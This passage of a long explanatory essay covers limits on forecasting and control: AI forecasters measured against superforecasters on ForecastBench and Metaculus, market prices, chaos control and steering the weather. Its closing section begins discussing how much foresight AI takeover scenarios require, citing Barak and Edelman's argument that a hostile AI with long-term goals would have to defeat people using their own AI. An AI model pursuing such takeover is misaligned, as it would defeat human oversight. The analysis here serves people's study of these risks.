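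Developers may be able to fix much of this. Yang and Zhang found that models could produce the right proportions by writing code to make the random choice. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that lets a model randomise well enough to defend itself against a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent. Foster's models also followed stated probabilities closely when they had a random-number tool, but most remained exploitable in the game, where they had to work out the probabilities themselves. Foster did not test the companies' most capable models.

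Copying also makes AI agents easier to study than people, whose decisions nobody can rerun. Anyone with a copy of an agent's model and instructions can run it a thousand times before dealing with the real agent. Foster points out that users of the same model may share its biases, so an opponent could learn from one agent how to beat many others.

Shared models could make totals harder to predict for a forecaster without such a copy, because the forecaster's errors about individual agents would not fully cancel out. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the average choice of a million agents has a standard deviation 71% as large as that of a single agent's choice.

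Identical agents could also make the overall reaction to a public forecast change abruptly. Human drivers differ in how much traffic they will tolerate, so a slightly worse traffic forecast makes only a few of them change route. Ten thousand cars running the same software could all switch at once, which would break the continuity that Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem requires. Companies could avoid this by giving their cars different thresholds or making their route choices partly random.

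Agents that predict one another may cause further instability. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulates agents competing for a resource. Some choose their moves by predicting the future, while others respond only to present conditions. A few predictors among many simple agents did well, and looking further ahead helped them. When most agents were predictors, those that relied more on prediction got less of the resource. The system also became highly sensitive to its starting state, as chaotic systems are. The authors expect the same instability wherever strongly connected predictors have conflicting interests, but their evidence comes from a single simple model. Real markets and roads also have rules, delays and human supervisors that could reduce the instability.

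## How good the best forecasters are and how much room is left

If most of the error in forecasts of world events is irreducible, AI forecasters should improve only until they are about as accurate as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect roughly this in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

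Narayanan and Kapoor start from chess, where machines are far ahead because people calculate slowly. They think that few real-world tasks reward speed so heavily, and that people can build narrow tools for the ones that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. They argue that chance makes a large part of the error in forecasting unavoidable, and that people already forecast almost as accurately as possible.

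The last step combines the claim that irreducible error is large with the claim that the best human forecasters have removed nearly all other error. Evidence on wars, epidemics and online cascades supports the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a forecaster can face a lot of irreducible error and still reason badly about what is predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings, such as stating probabilities that are too high or too low. Their prediction allows for AI matching the best human forecasters, so only a clear and lasting AI lead would refute it.

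### The human record

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He spent two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average the experts did little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

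From 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues ran a team of volunteers in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament and called the top 2% superforecasters. The superforecasters' results showed that some people are reliably more accurate than others and can predict further ahead. But most of the questions closed within about a year, so the tournament provided little evidence about longer-range forecasts.

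Knowing more about a subject doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups may have reached the limit of how accurately these questions could be predicted, or each may have had a different weakness.

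Large crowds of forecasters are quite well *calibrated*, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, where this was generally true. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, and the analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters who know about such bias can correct for it, so this error is reducible.

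### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half are *market questions*, which come from public forecasting sites. Some of these sites are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

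In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

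AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute gave more weight to market questions because many require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system now ranked slightly above the superforecasters on these questions too.

The strongest objections come from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and have not competed since. The AI systems are answering different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although Tetlock's experiments had shown that teams do better. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from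 Good Judgment, adds that about eight people answered each question, whereas the company's most basic service uses at least 16.

Good Judgment also considers many of the questions too easy for a machine. Dataset questions have long records and clear historical frequencies, and some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The benchmark includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but most of the questions resolved so far had short horizons. The results therefore give little evidence about how well anyone can forecast distant or unprecedented events, where foresight would be most valuable.

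The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide more recent human scores. It had apparently published no results by early December.

### Forecasting or copying the market

AI systems can also score well by copying market prices. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

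*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who copied the prices in the participants' instructions, which were ten days old by the time forecasts were due, would have scored about 71 on ForecastBench. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than a copier would.

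Dominus then compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly better than the market price when tested alone. On the 57 market questions with answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

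The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some cited them in their explanations, so copying the prices didn't give the systems an unfair advantage over people. But the copying does show that most of the systems added little to the prices. The institute's own simpler models scored 68 with the prices and only 51.5 without them.

The same data suggest that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. If the superforecasters' advantage is real, better judgement removed 17% of the market's error on those questions. Ten more days of news also removed about 9% of the market's error. Across 3,175 questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.084 ten days before the due date and 0.077 on the due date.

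Good Judgment cites interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve as evidence that people can still see where markets are wrong. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past decisions, and it relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's sometimes fell below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.006, where 0 is perfect. Good Judgment says its forecasters have a longer record of beating the market on these decisions, which would be much stronger evidence.

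### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by running new contests between people and AI systems, or *bots*. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026:

1. Bots answered 297 questions on subjects from elections to car sales, all with answers due by the end of May.
2. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments.
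3. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals had not answered, and made the best ten into a team.
4. It combined each team's forecasts and compared the two teams on the 99 shared questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative average means the professionals were more accurate. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome the professionals considered 50% likely.

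| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when the professionals say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so any real difference between the teams was probably small. In July, Good Judgment was still citing a statement by Metaculus that its professionals had led by a large margin in every contest, but this was not true of the spring or summer contest.

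Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining forecasts helped the bots up to a point, but a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, because adding weak forecasters makes a combined forecast worse.

These contests meet several of Good Judgment's objections, since the human forecasts are new, the professionals can discuss the questions, and both sides forecast the same events. But the questions all resolve within a few months, so the contests can't show whether AI would forecast better or worse than people five years ahead, where Tetlock's experts were close to chance.

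Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with about fifty questions a season. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. A bot's rank depends heavily on which people it is compared with. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that a bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but 33rd out of 54 among those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

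Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting. Bots have caught up remarkably fast, but they do not yet have a clear lead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have already falsified some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will, but for forecasting this is premature.

An AI that is no more accurate than a good human can still be more useful, because it can make far more forecasts and act on them sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor may underrate this advantage. In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It read over 200 sources and put the chance at 7%, in five minutes and for $8. Human superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars. The founder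 of one company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but that it couldn't repeat this because the easy profits were gone. Stories like this come from people with something to sell, and people who lost money have less reason to tell theirs.

### How little markets add to simple rules

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) provides evidence that forecasters soon run out of predictable structure to use. It compares markets with simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

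For football, their crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game. A slightly better one also used each team's results in its last 16 games:

P(home team wins) = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away)/2,

where R is the share of those games that the team won. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors won 8, the model gives the home team a 70.5% chance. It ignores injuries, tactics and the weather, all of which gamblers in Las Vegas can take into account, with more than $1 billion a year at stake on football.

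For games, the researchers measured the typical error in predicting the final margin in points. For films, they measured the error in predicting the logarithm of opening-weekend revenue. The simple film model used only the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for the film.

| | Crudest model | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football margin, typical error | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
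| Film takings, typical error | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Football, skill over the crudest model | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Film, skill over the crudest model | 0 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The market's typical error was 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts capture nearly all the predictive power in these fields, and that prediction may have rather severe limits.

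Leagues design sport to be unpredictable, which might explain why the market had only a small advantage over the simple model. American football, for example, caps total salaries to keep the teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, and the market's advantage stayed small. They also included films, because nobody plans a film to make its takings hard to guess.

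The film results also show that better forecasting methods can add little even when a subject is highly predictable. Most of the accuracy in predicting film takings comes from two easily observed numbers. In football, every method left most of the variation unexplained. The study didn't measure irreducible error in either case. It showed that the methods of 2010 reached similar accuracy. They might have reached the limit of predictability, or gamblers and modellers might have been missing the same things.

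### Three guesses at the ceiling

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, has since argued that AI may plateau at or slightly above human level. Alexander replied in August 2026 with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70%.

His first point is that the gains can seem larger or smaller depending on how they are described. In football, knowing the teams' records reduced the typical error by 0.8 points, and using the market's forecast instead reduced it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) The market's extra information therefore reduced the error by half as much as the teams' records did, which sounds more impressive than 3%.

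He also argues that world events are more predictable than sport. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The football markets improved on that by 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 on their questions, most of which concern geopolitics. Part of that gap exists because some of the questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Part of it may come from knowing that most questions on the site resolve to no. If a third resolve to yes, someone who always forecasts 33% scores 0.22 without knowing anything about the events. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, which is the most a better forecaster could remove.

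To guess how much of it is removable, Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus's scores:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose AI | 20 |
| Metaculus crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

He then takes three past improvements and supposes that the best possible AI would surpass the best people by a similar amount:

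- **From simple models to markets.** If the best possible AI improved on people as much as the markets of 2010 improved on simple models, it would score 56.
- **From professionals to Samotsvety.** Samotsvety is a team of exceptionally successful forecasters. If AI beat them by as much as they beat ordinary professionals, it would score 65.
- **From human to machine chess.** Chess programs can now give the best humans an advantage of about 2.4 pawns and still compete with them. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns and equates it with three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster. Applying the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals gives a score of about 85.

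Finally, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%. He estimates that, on average, an AI with a score of 56 would give it a 54% chance, one with a score of 65 would give it 56%, and one with a score of 85 would give it 62%.

Even the lowest of Alexander's three ceilings, 54%, would give an AI a large advantage over the market. Suppose a well-calibrated AI looks at many markets priced at 50% and forecasts 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest. The events happen 64% of the time in the first group and 36% in the second, so its average forecast for the events that do happen is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54%. An AI at this ceiling could therefore be right to disagree with the market by 14 percentage points on a typical question. Buying a contract for 50 cents when it has a 64% chance of paying $1 yields an average profit of 28%, until the AI's own trades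 move the price. At the highest ceiling, 62%, the AI would typically forecast about 75% or 25%. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

The inputs are too weak to support any of the three figures. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic. The second estimate adds the team's lead over the professionals to its score, which gives 65 if the score is 50 but only 45 if it is 40. The chess comparison suggests adding three times the lead, which gives 95 or 55 for the same two scores. Alexander's figure of 85 lies between these, and he doesn't show how he got it. He also admits that he did some of the conversions using rough arithmetic and increasing help from AI, and that his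 scale distorts the differences he wants to measure.

Chess is also a poor guide because forecasters often lack the facts that will decide the outcome. Chess players can see the whole board, so a better player can always gain by thinking further ahead. The chess record shows that top human reasoning can be far from perfect, but we can't use it to estimate how much forecasting error comes from reasoning.

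The exercise does show that the ceiling on accuracy must differ from one kind of question to another. A question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 probably has more room for better reasoning than a football game does. Alexander suggests that someone with a perfect understanding of AI and economics could almost know the answer, because it depends largely on facts about technology that already hold. This is too strong, since laws, wars and public resistance could also decide it.

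### Whether accuracy is still rising

Accuracy has risen steadily with newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best Brier score of a language model on ForecastBench fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. Superforecasters were then 0.017 ahead, and the institute projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Models seem to have caught up by July. On Alexander's scale, AI has been gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best specialised systems would rise from 30 to 56, the lowest of his three ceilings, in about two and a half years.

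None of these trends isolates the effect of computing power. Newer models usually have more training computation, but they also have better training methods and more recent knowledge, and their developers have improved the software that searches for news and combines forecasts. Metaculus estimated in 2025 that this software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Newer models also aren't always better. In the spring contest, GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.2 with the same instructions, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

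The best direct evidence comes from varying how much computation a model uses while forecasting. Metaculus ran eight models twice, once normally and once with more reasoning before each answer, and all eight did better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If more reasoning made no difference, all eight would improve by chance only once in 256 trials, though the results were not fully independent because the models answered the same questions. Without the extra reasoning, the models were not making full use of the information they had. But they were weaker than the professionals, so the extra reasoning may only have helped them notice what people could already see.

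Information also matters, though it is harder to say how much. Many bot makers told Metaculus that the quality of their research limited their results, but Metaculus found no clear differences in accuracy when it gave one model different search tools.

Some forecasting errors are avoidable. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander notes that superforecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A single surprise like this is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but repeated errors in the same direction mean that forecasters could have done better with what they knew. Alexander also reports that a test about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would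 affect the stock market, and that specialists think it still trails the best superforecasters on such questions.

Alexander expects a fairly clear answer on which of the two views is right within one year, and a settled one within two. The small number of questions in each test could make this difficult. In the example of the AI that says 64% or 36%, its average lead over the market on Metaculus's scoring formula would be 4 points. The margin of error in the spring contest was 3.6 points, so that lead would be barely detectable in a single season. Three seasons would reduce the margin to about 2.1 points. Confirming a lead of 1 point would take about 1,300 questions. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer 2026 fits both continued progress and a plateau at the human level.

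If AI led professionals who can work together by 4 points or more over several seasons, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A score that stayed near zero for two years while models improved at other tasks would support their view, particularly if extra reasoning no longer helped. Organisers would also have to control which tools the professionals use, because people who consult the latest AI will tend to improve along with it and might never fall behind, even if AI became far better than unaided people.

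Even if forecasters' accuracy plateaued for a long time, we couldn't tell whether they had reached the limit or shared the same blind spots, because nobody can rerun a real election to find its true probability. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a partial answer using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, play it forward many times and count how often each outcome occurs. Alexander describes this as a way to test conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers could also use it to measure how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones, which is impossible in tournaments on world events.

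## Steering a system that cannot be forecast far ahead

Forecasters in a tournament can't influence the events they predict. Someone who can act on a system while watching it needs much less foresight, because each forecast only has to last until the next correction. A driver who has memorised a winding road would still crash if she drove it blindfolded, but she can drive all day with her eyes open. When blindfolded, she is following an *open-loop plan*, which is fixed in advance and carried out without correction. Opening her eyes lets her use *feedback*, which means observing the result of each step and correcting the next one. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* points out that an open-loop controller can't compensate for disturbances as they arrive.

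### Correcting an error that grows fivefold

Suppose a machine has to keep a ball on a chosen path, and any deviation grows fivefold per step, as in Heninger's pinball calculation. Without correction, a 1 mm deviation grows to 2.5 cm in two steps, and an atom-sized one reaches about the same size in twelve.

Now suppose the machine measures the deviation after every step and pushes the ball back until only a tenth of the deviation remains. A deviation of 1 mm grows to 5 mm, and the push reduces it to 0.5 mm. The next cycle reduces it to 0.25 mm. Real systems also suffer new disturbances. If these add at most 0.1 mm per cycle, a deviation of e mm becomes at most 0.5e + 0.1 mm, which settles at 0.2 mm or less. The corrected ball will therefore be within 0.2 mm of its path after a million steps, even though nobody could predict where the uncorrected ball would be after twenty.

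This works because the deviation's growth factor multiplied by the fraction left after each correction is less than 1. If each correction left a quarter of the deviation, the deviation would grow by 25% per cycle. If each correction removed nine-tenths of the deviation but came only every second step, the deviation would grow 25-fold between corrections and be 2.5 times as large after each cycle.

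### How much a controller has to observe

The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum information a controller must receive to keep an unstable system within bounds. Each independent direction in which deviations grow requires a number of bits per step equal to the base-2 logarithm of its growth factor per step, and the minimum is the sum over these directions. For example, a single direction with fivefold growth requires log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per step. Directions in which deviations shrink require none.

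Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, describe a simple case that shows where the number comes from. The controller knows that the ball is within a distance C of its path, on one side or the other. A sensor divides this range into M equal parts and reports which part contains the ball, and the controller pushes the middle of that part onto the path. The remaining uncertainty is C/M. It then grows fivefold, and a new disturbance adds up to B:

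new C = 5C/M + B.

With five possible messages, C increases by B at every step. With six, it settles at 6B, and with ten, at 2B. Six is therefore the smallest fixed number of messages that keeps C bounded. If the number can vary from step to step, an average of about 2.3 bits per step is enough.

Kostina and colleagues proved that the same minimum holds even if a disturbance is occasionally enormous. Their controller regularly checks whether the system has left the expected range and, if it has, searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system. If deviations grow by less than a factor of two at each step, as in many real systems, the sensor needs to send only one bit per step.

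Steering a chaotic system with one unstable direction requires log₂ e, or about 1.4, bits of information per Lyapunov time, which even a cheap chip can handle. Steering the atmosphere would take far more, because it has an enormous number of unstable directions and somebody has to observe all the ones that matter. The theorem is simplest for linear systems, in which deviations always grow by the same factor. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding a state near one point is a fundamentally different problem from recovering from any starting state.

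Good control therefore depends on observation and speed, and also on the power to act, which the theorem assumes. Suppose the machine can move the ball by at most 1 mm per step. A deviation of 0.2 mm would grow to 1 mm, which the machine could fully correct. But a deviation of 0.3 mm would grow to 1.5 mm, the machine could reduce it only to 0.5 mm, and it would keep growing despite further corrections. Any deviation above 0.25 mm grows faster than this machine can correct it, so a weak controller has to catch errors while they are still small.

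### Holding a chaotic system in place

A chaotic system typically passes close to an infinite number of repeating orbits. All of them are unstable, so it soon drifts away again. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep the system on one of them:

1. Record the system's behaviour and identify some of its short repeating orbits.
2. Choose the orbit on which the system performs best.
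3. Measure how fast the system leaves that orbit and how a small change in one adjustable setting shifts it.
4. Wait until the system happens to come close to the orbit.
5. Adjust the setting slightly in each cycle to bring the system back.

The method does not require the system's equations, but a simple equation shows how small the adjustments can be. The rule x → 3.9x(1 − x) is chaotic. One value, about 0.7436, would repeat for ever, but any small deviation from it nearly doubles at each step. To cancel a deviation, the controller changes the multiplier, 3.9, by ten times the deviation. For example, if x is 0.7456, which is 0.002 too high, the controller raises the multiplier to 3.92, and the next value is within 0.0001 of the target. Without the change, the next value would be 0.7398, almost twice as far from the target as before. If the controller can change the multiplier by only 1%,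 it has to wait until x comes within 0.004 of the target, which typically happens within a few hundred steps.

Smaller nudges require a longer wait. In Ott and colleagues' numerical example, their formula implies that nudges a tenth as large would make the average wait about 15 times as long. Noise can also knock the system off its orbit, after which it wanders chaotically until it happens to return.

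Later in 1990, another team used the method on a magnetic ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field. They held it on an orbit that repeated every cycle, then on one that repeated every two, and switched between them at will. PSW Science's *The 2,032nd Meeting of the Society* reports that chaos control also increased a laser's output 15-fold, and that its first successful use in biology was on heart cells that a drug had made fire at chaotic intervals.

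Chaos can help a controller reach a distant state quickly. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used small nudges to direct simple chaotic systems to a chosen target, despite some noise. If deviations grow fivefold per step, pushing a ball by a thousandth of a millimetre moves it by 1.6 cm six steps later. But an unnoticed error of the same size has just as large an effect. A single tiny push can therefore steer a system only about as far ahead as someone can forecast it, and steering it further requires more observations and more pushes.

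### Avoiding the chaos

Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Each catch removes the error that has built up, so the player never has to predict more than one shot ahead. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers release extra balls to make it chaotic again.

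Engineers also change the system itself to make it more predictable. AI Impacts observes that designed objects tend not to be chaotic, because unpredictable motion makes a design harder to plan. Rails, for example, leave a train's position uncertain only along the track. Fluids are harder to constrain, though engineers usually try to keep them flowing smoothly. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, and connects this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities are less complex than ones that grow without a plan.

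Redesigning a system makes it easier to forecast, but usually takes much more power than nudging it. Ott and colleagues developed their method for cases where a large and possibly costly alteration isn't available. A planner who wants people to behave as predictably as trains first needs enough authority to restrict what they can do.

### Where feedback fails

A correction may arrive too late. If a sensor locates the ball to within 0.1 mm but the push comes three steps later, the ball could be 12.5 mm from its predicted position. Kostina and colleagues show that control can still be possible in their linear system with a constant delay, but the ball strays further before each correction takes effect, and a real ball may fall off the table. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts Ott and colleagues' method to systems that change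 as fast as the controller can react. The controller calculates each nudge one or more cycles in advance. A slower controller therefore needs a longer forecast, which is hard to get when errors grow quickly.

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a planner who repeatedly adjusts to a changing environment. They found that short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, and can be more important even when each adjustment is costly. But some decisions can't be corrected later. The American Economic Association contrasts this planner with farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later if the weather turns out badly. They need a forecast for the whole season, and better feedback can't replace it.

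Opponents can use feedback too. Suppose one side pushes a system by one unit per step, and a rival then removes half of the total deviation each time. The deviation left after each step never exceeds one unit, however long the pushing continues, and it fades once the pushing stops. A small push that needs months to build up will therefore achieve little against a rival who keeps correcting it. The rival must notice the deviation and be strong enough to reverse it, but doesn't need to understand the plan. Rivals can also randomise their moves, which can make even the next one hard to forecast.

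### Weather, where forecasts are good and control is poor

Forecasters can predict large weather patterns about ten days ahead, but nobody can reliably steer a storm. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and observers on another aircraft saw the winds weaken. The US government then ran Project STORMFURY from 1962 to 1981 to test whether seeding weakens hurricanes, but never confirmed a robust effect. A Japanese research programme aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

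*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback control on a simulated cyclone. Every hour for three days, without access to the storm's true state, the controller combined imperfect observations with 100 one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour from the air near the sea. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment. The exception had the most narrowly targeted interventions. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the sea surface.

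The controller needed forecasts only one hour ahead, but its interventions were enormous. It removed about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or nearly 300,000 tonnes over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues equate this with reducing evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. They say a chemical film on the water might achieve this, but nobody has shown that it would work on a rough ocean, and the crew would have to keep moving as the storm changed. The team ran each version on only one storm, so the success rate is unknown.

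Controlling a single region is also difficult because errors keep flowing in from outside. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, simulated a simpler chaotic system 100 times. Strong enough controls spread over the whole area kept the system on the desired course, but when the same controls covered only 1/256 of the area, it soon left that course. Regional control lasts longer as the controls get stronger, but only with the logarithm of their strength, so each doubling adds about the same short period. Control also lasted longer when the desired course differed from the natural one mainly inside the region, which suggests that an isolated rain cloud would be easier to control than part of a large weather system.

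Sawada also explains why being able to forecast the atmosphere doesn't make it possible to control it. Data assimilation adjusts a simulation to match the real atmosphere, and steering would do the reverse. But forecasters can change a simulation as much as they like, whereas nobody can make changes that large to the atmosphere.

More computing power could help researchers find where a small nudge has the greatest effect. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes how small corrections kept Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model in one of its two main patterns of behaviour. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes diverting extreme weather with small, well-timed nudges, but says that finding the best time, place and strength in a full model of the atmosphere is computationally impractical.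 A much larger computer might make that search feasible, but somebody would still have to deliver the nudges and correct them as errors grew.

### Whether control can exceed prediction

Some people in the debate over Heninger and Johnson's argument have claimed that no agent can control more than it can predict. The closest thing to a proof is a theorem in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. If uncertainty about a system is measured in bits, a controller that gathers *n* bits of information can reduce that uncertainty by at most *n* bits more than the best controller that gathers none.

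Suppose a ball is under one of eight cups, which is three bits of uncertainty, and a player can only swap cups. Swapping them blindly doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If the player learns which half of the cups the ball is in, which is one bit, they can swap the two halves if it is on the right and do nothing if it is on the left. The ball is then under one of the four cups on the left, and two bits of uncertainty remain. If the ball is instead loose on a tray, tilting the tray sends it to the same corner from anywhere, so the player can remove all the uncertainty without learning where the ball was.

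The claim that control requires prediction is roughly right if "predict" means knowing what an action will do before the next correction. Someone who doesn't know which way a tray tilts can't use it to move a ball to a chosen corner. But the claim is wrong if it means that control can't last longer than a forecast of the undisturbed system. A thermostat can hold a room at 20°C all winter without a weather forecast. Because of that control, its owner can predict the room's temperature in February without knowing when the heating will switch on.

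Heninger and Johnson's argument for diminishing returns to intelligence is therefore strong for long plans carried out without feedback, but weaker for an agent that can keep observing and correcting. Even with feedback, greater intelligence doesn't always help. A thermostat works by comparing the measured temperature with the set one, and a highly intelligent controller with slow sensors or weak actuators can do worse than a simple one that responds sooner and more forcefully.

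## How much foresight AI takeover scenarios need

Limits on prediction weaken some AI takeover scenarios far more than others, because feedback reduces the need for foresight. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that an AI could beat people at long-term planning, so they think these limits weaken nearly all such scenarios.

### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept that AI may become far more capable than people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. They then argue as follows:

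1. People will have AI of their own, so a hostile AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who use AI for short-term ones.
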